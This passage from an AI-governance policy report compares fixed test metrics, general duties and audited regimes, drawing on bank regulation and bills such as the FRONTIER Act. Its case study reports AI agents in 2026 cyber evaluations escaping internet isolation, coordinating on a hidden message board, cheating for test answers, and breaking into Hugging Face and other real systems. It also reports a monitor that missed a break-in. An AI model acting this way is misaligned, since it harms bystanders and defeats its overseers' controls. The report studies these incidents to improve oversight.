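The result may not transfer to AI. Australian inspectors visited many similar homes and could see how residents lived, whereas an AI auditor has only a handful of developers to learn from and must judge the risk of disasters that have not happened. The inspectors also worked for the government, so a home could not replace a strict team with a lenient one. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since everyone who worked on the Nimrod safety case could agree that the aircraft was safe when it wasn't.

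An auditor with eleven weeks may still do better with the five questions at the start of this section than with hundreds of detailed controls. An authority could test this by giving the same safety case to two teams and comparing their ratings before the teams confer.

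## Which approach copes better with unforeseen capabilities?

A general duty copes better than a fixed list, mainly because developers can act on it within weeks of discovering an unforeseen capability. It does much less to help anyone predict such capabilities. In 2026, AI models from four companies broke into real computer systems during security tests. A list of metrics written a year earlier would probably have missed this behaviour, and the tests the developers chose themselves also missed it.

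The argument for a general duty is that a list can include only the dangers its writers have thought of. A score on AISI's simulated network, for example, shows whether a model can take over the network, but not whether the model will stay inside it. A developer that has to assess and reduce all systemic risks, as the EU requires, must deal with a new danger even if no official has named it.

### The break-ins of 2026

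In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. To find the answers to the test, they then broke into parts of the company's research network and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Agents that were supposed to work separately had set up a message board to share what they found. About 1,200 of them found the board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to the local news site Mission Local.

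Two days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January. Meta disclosed a similar case, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and Google later confirmed another.

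A regulator writing a list of cyber metrics in the summer of 2025 would probably have borrowed from the tests developers were already running. Anthropic's first such test, in February 2025, was Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. A high score would have been a useful warning that the model could do damage, and might have led to tighter security. But it would not have shown whether the model would attack a bystander to complete its task.

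Cheating could even have raised the score, because OpenAI's grading program did not check how the agents got their answers. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the program checked their method.

The developers' own choice of tests did no better. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had not anticipated the break-ins in its pre-release testing. It had never run a cyber exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no intended solution within its scope. Tasks that looked impossible were also a factor at OpenAI. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board.

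There had been earlier signs of the behaviour. The Institute for Law & AI points out that METR had reported a few months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same recklessness in its models. People were surprised only by how far the models would go, and a general duty is of little help if nobody follows up early signs like these.

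A fixed rule that someone must check before every run that the test systems are cut off from the internet might have done more. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the systems had been cut off as intended. If so, the rule would have prevented them without anyone having to predict how the models would behave. It would have been less effective at OpenAI, where the models used previously unknown software flaws to get out. So a fixed list can protect against unforeseen behaviour if it includes precautions as well as metrics.

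### How the compute threshold ages

Most AI laws fix only one technical number, the amount of training computation used to determine which models the law covers. A poor choice of number can leave a dangerous model outside the law.

The EU chose 10^25 operations to capture the most advanced models of the time, and the European Commission estimates that training one costs tens of millions of euros. The American figure of 10^26 comes from a 2023 executive order, since revoked. Illinois uses the same number, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Neither figure marks a known point of danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research showing that models above 10^26 are particularly likely to cause a catastrophe. California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, also used 10^26, which most of the bill's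 supporters saw as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4.

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is g, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take less than 10^25 after

log 10 / log g years

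That is about two years if g is 3, and about seven months if g is 60.

Sudden improvements matter as much as steady ones. In 2024 developers began training models to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), this cut the computation needed for the same performance in the first and largest stage of training roughly tenfold. That reduction is as large as the gap between the European and American thresholds. GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at coding and search. Epoch AI expected training computation to start growing again after GPT-5.

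A model can also gain ability after training if its user pays for more computation, which lets it try a problem many times or reason about it for longer. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it uses more computation when answering. None of the three threshold regimes Ansari compares, in the EU, the United States and Britain, counts this additional computation.

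The threshold also covers a growing number of ordinary models. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with 45 to 148 of them above 10^26. The American state laws partly avoid this problem by reserving their heavier duties for companies with large revenues.

These two errors call for opposite corrections. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed the EU to raise its threshold to spare local firms. *The Closing Window* argues that a threshold must be lowered once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. Raising the threshold would miss more of the efficient models, while lowering it would add hundreds of harmless ones to the regulator's work.

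The EU can reduce both errors by using judgment. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes designating ESM3, a biology model trained with only 10^24 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computation each year. This would cover a large developer's small models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, which was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations but beat many frontier models at maths and coding. It would miss a small company with an unusually efficient method.

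Regulators' power to update the number also varies. The European Commission can change it without a new law, and its *General FAQ* states that it must do so when technology requires it. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under the final law, the Department of Technology only advises the legislature, in yearly reports starting in 2027.

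Regulators do not always use the powers they have. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, it still had not committed to one in April 2026, although experts and governments had urged it to.

### How long each kind of rule takes to change

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later. The last column of the table shows how many releases would occur during each process at that pace.

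| Instrument | Example | Time taken | Releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safeguards | Anthropic, from finding three break-ins (24 July 2026) to describing its changes (31 August) | 5 weeks | Less than 1 |
| Official guidelines | European Commission, from opening its consultation (22 April 2025) to publication (18 July) | 12 weeks | 1 |
| Code of practice | EU code, from the first drafting meeting (September 2024) to publication (July 2025) | 9 months | 4 |
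| Agency rule | Federal Reserve stress tests, from proposal (October 2025) to final vote (September 2026) | 11 months | 4 |
| Statute | California, from the veto of SB 1047 (September 2024) to SB 53 taking effect (January 2026) | 15 months | 6 |

The comparison is rough. Some of these examples created new rules and others changed existing ones, and the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding. The Federal Reserve's rule applies to banks, and is included because American agencies have yet to complete a comparable rule for frontier models. A law can also take much longer to take effect than to pass. The governor of Illinois signed that state's AI law on 6 July 2026, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

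Politicians can react faster when they leave the details for later. By 18 September, about eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Newsom had ordered California's agencies to develop new AI safety plans, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. But a plan does not yet bind any developer.

So only developers, not regulators, can change their tests between one model and the next. To keep prescribed tests up to date, a regulator would have to be able to replace them in under three months, without a full public consultation each time. The developers' speed is also a risk, because a company can loosen its framework as quickly as it can tighten it.

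### Dangers that developers overlook

A general duty can fail because it relies on the developer to notice the danger. A developer may miss it, or may prefer not to look, since searching costs money and a discovery could delay a release. The bank in Leitner and Yilmaz's theory chose a cruder risk model for a similar reason.

The 2026 incidents provide good evidence that OpenAI missed warning signs, but no evidence that it deliberately avoided learning about them. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what this activity meant. OpenAI blocked one route, rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing, but the agents were back on the internet within days. An alert led the company to investigate on 19 July. By then, Hugging Face had detected the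 intrusion and shut it down by itself, according to KQED.

Anthropic took about seven months to find its January break-in, and it started looking only because of what had happened at OpenAI. The first incidents it found affected three organisations. Anthropic could reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

An auditor might not have noticed either. An auditor carrying out an Illinois-style compliance audit of Anthropic in June 2026 would have found that the company regularly ran cyber tests, with outside partners and a growing set of benchmarks. No document required the one exercise that was missing, so the auditor would have had no deviation to report.

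An adequacy auditor could have objected, but only after thinking of the exercise. If the developer had replied that the risk was far-fetched, the auditor would have had no agreed standard to support the objection. When Fannie Mae's stress test went out of date, critics could at least compare a published forecast with actual defaults.

### Duties to search and to report

If developers have a duty to search for new risks, an auditor can check how they search, even though nobody can say in advance what they should find. The auditor can ask how many test records the developer reviews, how soon after each run, and who is told about anything odd. In June, OpenAI would have done badly on the last of these questions.

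Anthropic's later search shows that a developer can do this on a very large scale. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found the same four break-ins and no others as serious, but its first, smaller search had missed one of the four. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. So a developer could search diligently and still miss the worst case.

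Incident reports help because several developers are likely to have the same problem at once. Anthropic found its first three break-ins within three days of OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI made that announcement voluntarily. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, yet a state official told lawmakers in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

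The list of reportable incidents was therefore a fixed list, and it failed at the first major unforeseen incident, less than a year after it was written. Such definitions depend heavily on the harm done. New York's law, for instance, requires a developer to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers could instead require a report whenever a model enters a system without authorisation, whether or not anyone is hurt. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen its law, and *Trust but Verify* concludes that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

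A reporting deadline can't start until somebody notices the incident, so a duty to report works only alongside a duty to search. Penalties can discourage that search, because a developer that expects a fine for what it finds has a reason not to look. To avoid this, American aviation regulators usually waive the penalty for pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations. An AI law could do the same for developers that promptly report incidents, and fine only those that hide them.

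Testers can start to measure a new danger once someone has reported it. After the break-ins, Anthropic built a misconfigured exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation. Still, a regulator could now require every developer to run such a test, which nobody had thought to do in 2025.

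## Can a regime combine fixed and audited metrics?

Yes, and bank regulators have done so since the 1990s. They let banks build their own risk models, but they also compare the estimates with later results, limit how far a bank's figure can fall below a standard one, and have different banks rate the same assets. AI regulators could copy all of this except the comparison with later results, because catastrophes are too rare to test anyone's forecasts. Most proposals for AI regulation also combine the two approaches, and they differ mainly in who decides whether a developer's safety work is good enough.

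### Checking forecasts against results

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, published rules in 1996 under which the regulator fixes the metric and the bank builds the model that estimates it. The metric is value at risk, the daily trading loss that should be exceeded on only one day in 100. The regulator and the bank then backtest the model by counting breaches, or days when losses exceeded the estimate, over the past 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 breaches on average.

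The bank's capital requirement was normally its average value at risk over a ten-day period, times a multiplier that rose with the number of breaches.

| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance for an accurate model | Chance for a model breached twice as often as it should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% | 3% |

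An accurate model almost never reaches the red zone by bad luck, so regulators can presume that a model in that zone is faulty. But a fairly bad model has a good chance of staying in the green zone for a year.

The penalties are also mild. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is €100 million, which requires €300 million of capital, but the bank reports €80 million. If its profits and losses follow a normal curve, it will have about eight breaches a year, which raises the multiplier from 3 to 3.75. Its requirement is then 3.75 × 80 = €300 million, the same as if it had reported honestly. Until the breaches build up, it needs only €240 million, and in calm markets they may never build up. Later rules changed the risk measure and lowered the multipliers but kept the three zones.

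An AI developer could similarly forecast how often something measurable will happen, and the authority could count how often it does. Suppose Anthropic had forecast at most one break-in per million cyber test runs. Anthropic's first search found three in 141,006 runs. If the forecast had been right and the runs independent, the chance of finding three or more would have been about 1 in 2,400. The runs were not independent, because they shared a configuration error, but the count would still have been a good reason to question the forecast.

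However, a bank will almost certainly notice its trading losses, whereas Anthropic took seven months to find one of its break-ins. A developer that does not search its records will easily pass this kind of backtest.

Regulators and developers also cannot backtest the risk that matters most, that of a catastrophe. Suppose a developer estimates the yearly chance of one at 1 in 1,000, and it is really 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% at the developer's figure and 90% at the real one, so getting through those years without one would be almost no evidence of which figure is correct. An authority can check only incidents and precursors, such as a model entering a system without permission.

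The authority could also record developers' claims that a model cannot do something, and count how many prove wrong after release. A developer that makes 20 such claims a year, each with 95% confidence, should be wrong about once a year. If its confidence is justified, it will make four or more errors in only 2% of years. But if its real error rate is 15%, it will still make fewer than four errors in 65% of years. The authority would need several years of data to detect the higher rate, and by then the developer may have changed its methods.

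### A floor under the bank's own figure

The output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, limits how much a bank gains from its own models. Regulators calculate the bank's risk-weighted assets twice, once with its models and once with standard risk weights, and then use

max(own figure, 0.725 × standard figure)

The EU is phasing this in and will reach 72.5% in 2030. American regulators have proposed going further by dropping most of the models.

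For the earlier €100 million loan, an honest estimate gives a risk weight of 76% and an understated one gives 65%. If the standard weight is 100% and all the bank's loans are like this one, the floor raises the understated figure to 72.5%. Capital for the loan rises from €5.2 million to €5.8 million, compared with €6.1 million under the honest estimate. The floor recovers about two-thirds of the shortfall without a supervisor having to prove that the estimate was wrong.

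Once the floor takes effect, the bank's total capital requirement depends only on the standard weights. A risky loan then needs no more capital than a safe one in the same category, which was the weakness of the first Basel agreement.

For AI, an official test could set the required level of precautions, and the developer's own evidence could lower it by at most one level. Levels would probably work better than a percentage such as 72.5%, because banks can convert all their risks into an amount of capital, but there is no comparable measure for the risk of a cyberattack.

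An AI floor would also have the faults of the official test. If the test misses a danger, the floor is too low. If every new model gets the maximum score, the floor puts them all at or near the strictest level, no matter how good a developer's evidence is that its model is less dangerous.

### The same assets for every bank

Two banks may report different risks because they hold different loans or because one has a more lenient model. To separate these explanations, supervisors ask banks to apply their models to the same hypothetical portfolio.

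The Basel Committee published two such exercises in 2013. For one diversified trading portfolio, banks' models implied capital requirements from €13.4 million to €34.2 million. In the other, 32 banks rated similar borrowers. The differences could move a bank's capital ratio from a benchmark of 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, although 22 banks were within one percentage point of the benchmark. The EU now runs these comparisons every year. Supervisors must investigate banks whose figures are unusually low, but they must also avoid pushing every bank towards the same method.

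An AI authority could give every developer the same older model, with weights that anyone can download, and ask each to rate its cyber risk using its own tests and thresholds. If four developers rate the model "high" and one rates it "low", the authority would know whose methods to examine first, without having to decide which test is best.

Four or five developers are a small sample, though, and they may all overlook the same danger. A developer may also rate another developer's old model more strictly than its own, because it has no launch at stake.

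### Tests with secret questions

The British and American governments already run fixed tests that are hard for developers to game, because they write some of the questions themselves and do not publish them. In 2024 Britain's AISI tested several leading models on more than 600 unpublished chemistry and biology questions written by experts. In 2025 its American counterpart, CAISI, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

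Every developer faces the same test, and none can train on the answers. The authority also sees the results directly, so it does not depend on what the developer chooses to report.

Test tasks may leak once a model has answered them on its developer's computers. If five developers each release three models a year and each test uses 100 tasks, retiring the tasks after every test requires 1,500 new ones a year. The authority needs only 300 if it reuses tasks across developers but never twice with the same one, provided that developers don't share them. Keeping the tasks secret also doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

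The criteria for passing should still be public. Without them, developers cannot prepare and courts have little to review. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), reports that in June 2026 the White House effectively limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models without publicly explaining why, while OpenAI was asked to delay GPT-5.6. ARI's blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, objects that the administration regularly prevents releases on "unspecified criteria".

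A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to a Department of Energy programme for testing before release. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the proposal, called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. These developers could no longer decide whether the government tests their models. Every launch would also have to wait for one department, which would need enough staff to keep up with a new release every few weeks.

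### Starting with principles

Schuett and colleagues propose starting with principles and adding rules later, which would combine the two approaches over time. In the meantime, they want governments to urgently build their own expertise.

Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but are still better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Critics can point to a tension between these assumptions, since a regulator that knows too little to write a good cyber test may also know too little to spot a bad one, as Europe's bank supervisors found. The call to build expertise only partly answers this objection.

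The plan also needs a trigger for the move towards rules, because developers will have got used to their freedom by then. For example, a law could make a test compulsory once most developers use it.

Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum (2025) are more doubtful about fixed rules. In *Leashes, Not Guardrails*, they argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed barriers, and that governments should regulate how companies manage its risks. They compare this approach to a dog's leash, which allows some freedom but protects passers-by only if someone holds it.

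A developer can have excellent procedures and still release a dangerous model. Coglianese and Crum's answer is a regulator that oversees the company and steps in when necessary. That regulator still has to decide when to step in, and a fixed test could inform the decision even if it did not determine the outcome automatically.

### Levels of assurance

Audits vary greatly in depth, so a reader who sees only the word "audited" cannot tell how much to rely on the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

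| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time, relying heavily on information from the company | Best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
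| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and covers a fuller range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In a cyber audit at AAL-1, the auditor might spend two weeks testing a model that the company supplied. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the logs of abandoned tests and interview the staff who ran them. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to be sure that the company had not supplied a weaker model for testing than the one it uses internally.

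Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, a verdict on a model's cyber abilities might lapse when the developer gives the model new tools.

The levels measure confidence in the audit, not the safety of the model. For example, an AAL-4 audit could establish that a developer's safeguards are ineffective. Brundage and colleagues recognise that audits also need meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them, so the levels would have to be part of a wider regime. A law could require AAL-2 audits for the largest developers, while other rules set the standard for passing.

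### Federal standards that can only get stricter

ARI wants the government to supply those standards. Its blueprint covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a framework covering five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
- automated AI research
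- harmful manipulation
- models acting outside human control.

The developer would propose its own tests and thresholds and explain why they are sufficient. The regulator would set minimum standards for them and regularly update those standards, using developers' best practices, its own analysis and independent research.

ARI separates compliance from adequacy, much like the two kinds of audit described earlier. Government examiners would check both at first. Private verifiers could later take over much of the compliance work, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. Once the private market is mature, each developer would choose one verifier per area and the government would assign another. Any marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. Developers would pay into a fund that the regulator would run and use to pay the verifiers, much as in Gujarat.

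This depends on a government agency that can hire people who understand frontier models as well as developers do. ARI replies that the government can maintain deep expertise but probably cannot examine every developer continuously, so it might need private verifiers. The blueprint also works if a market for private verifiers never develops.

A second problem is the rule that standards can never fall below a level already set. This stops developers from weakening their commitments. ARI says each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its commitments in the past two years. But the rule could lock in a mistake, as with Fannie Mae's outdated model. ARI would allow the regulator to relax a technical requirement if the public's safety margin does not shrink. To use that exception, the regulator would need a reliable way to measure the margin, and current tests do not provide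 one.

Senior officials could immediately halt a model's development or use if it posed a danger that the standards missed. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The regime would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the most detailed combined regime before Congress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It went to two House committees and was still there in early September.

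The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and review them every year. The checks each developer faces would depend on its size over the previous three years.

| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Compliance audit every year |
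| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also an adequacy assessment at least every six months |

Only organisations with a federal licence could assess adequacy. To get one, an applicant would have to propose its benchmarks, metrics and methods, and explain how it would keep them up to date. The government would have to revoke the licence if technology made the methods obsolete. An assessor that concluded that a new capability undermined its last favourable report would have to send a correction within seven days. The government could order extra assessments to check whether earlier findings hold up, which would allow something like Gujarat's repeat measurements.

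The bill also defines "good enough", and this definition may be its weakest point. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, its expected damage is $10 billion. On a simple reading the model passes, although many people would not accept a 1% chance of such a disaster. The assessor would also need a forecast of the benefits, which the developer has a strong incentive to inflate.

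The section on adequacy sets fines for a developer that fails to hire an assessor, give it access or respond to its report. There is no fine for receiving a bad report, although regulations could specify when a developer must correct a problem. If an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend or restrict the model.

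Under the bill, developers would choose their assessors, who would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of wilful misconduct. ARI warns in its blueprint that nothing could be worse for AI safety than a strong market of verifiers who are immune from the consequences of their negligence. Immunity might attract firms to a market that barely exists, and ARI would accept limited protection as long as government examiners check the same risks, but the bill doesn't include that condition. It does require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to report every year on whether assessors remain independent.

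The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. Developers keep getting the same abilities from less computation, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold, and only Congress could extend the rules to cover it.

The sponsors defend the bill as targeted. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, cosponsor Scott Franklin said it avoids "one-size-fits-all mandates" and spares smaller companies. Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier draft would have required all large frontier developers to have both compliance and adequacy checked. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also have overridden state laws for three years, and that a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

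After the Hugging Face attack, another cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the bill to include rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. The bill already defines a reportable incident more broadly than some state laws do. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary, notes that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm, and that developers would have 72 hours to report. One of those triggers is losing control of a model.

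In September, senators were debating a looser approach, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The law would set a principle, and the government would audit whether developers met it. A coalition letter published by ARI (2026) urged senators to require independent audits and have the government set binding standards. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework that includes a role for federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*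 (2026).

### The cyber test under a combined regime

Suppose the authority that made The Last Ones its official test now replaces that rule with a combined one.

| Decision | What the authority fixes | What the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Attacks on computer networks, by a user or by the model itself | Any other cyber risk it finds |
| Metric | Share of runs that end in full takeover | Its own metrics, declared before testing |
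| Test | Three secret networks with 20 runs on each, safeguards off and a set token budget | Its own tests, with every run reported |
| Pass mark | At most 11 takeovers in 60 runs | Its own thresholds, subject to audit |
| Consequence | A minimum set of safeguards for any model that fails | Stricter safeguards if its own tests call for them |

The pass mark is 11 because that is the highest count at which the authority can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 30%. The authority also requires someone to check before every run that the test systems are cut off from the internet. It assigns the auditor, who stays with the developer between releases so that each audit does not start from nothing.

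A developer's new model takes over the networks in 9 of 60 runs, which passes the fixed test. Under a purely fixed rule, the developer could release it. But the developer had also declared a test of attacks through software suppliers, with a threshold of 10%, and the model succeeds in 24 of 100 attempts, so the developer has to report this and apply the safeguards. The auditor repeats 20 of the attempts, gets 5 successes and accepts the result. If the developer had set the threshold at 50%, the auditor would have had to ask why, and could have rejected it as inadequate.

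The developer's next model takes over the official networks in 30 of 60 runs. The developer says that details of the networks leaked into its training data and asks to use weaker safeguards than the rule requires. It may do so only if it publishes an explanation that the auditor accepts. The auditor tests the model on a new network, and it succeeds in 4 of 20 runs, or 20%. With so few runs, the true rate could easily be above 30%, so the auditor won't accept the explanation until the developer has paid for 40 more.

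The auditor's consent matters because explanations alone may not achieve much. Since the 1990s, British listed companies have had to follow a code of good governance or explain why they do not. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud found in 2010 that companies departing from the code often gave an uninformative explanation or none.

Developers and auditors could also give the official pass mark too much weight. Developers would have a reason to train their models until they scored 11, and an auditor under pressure could treat a pass as proof that everything else was fine. The authority could reduce this risk by changing the networks often and having a second auditor repeat some of the work. It could also compare developers' forecasts with their results. A developer that predicted 5 takeovers and got 30 would have to explain the difference, even if the leak turned out to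 be real.
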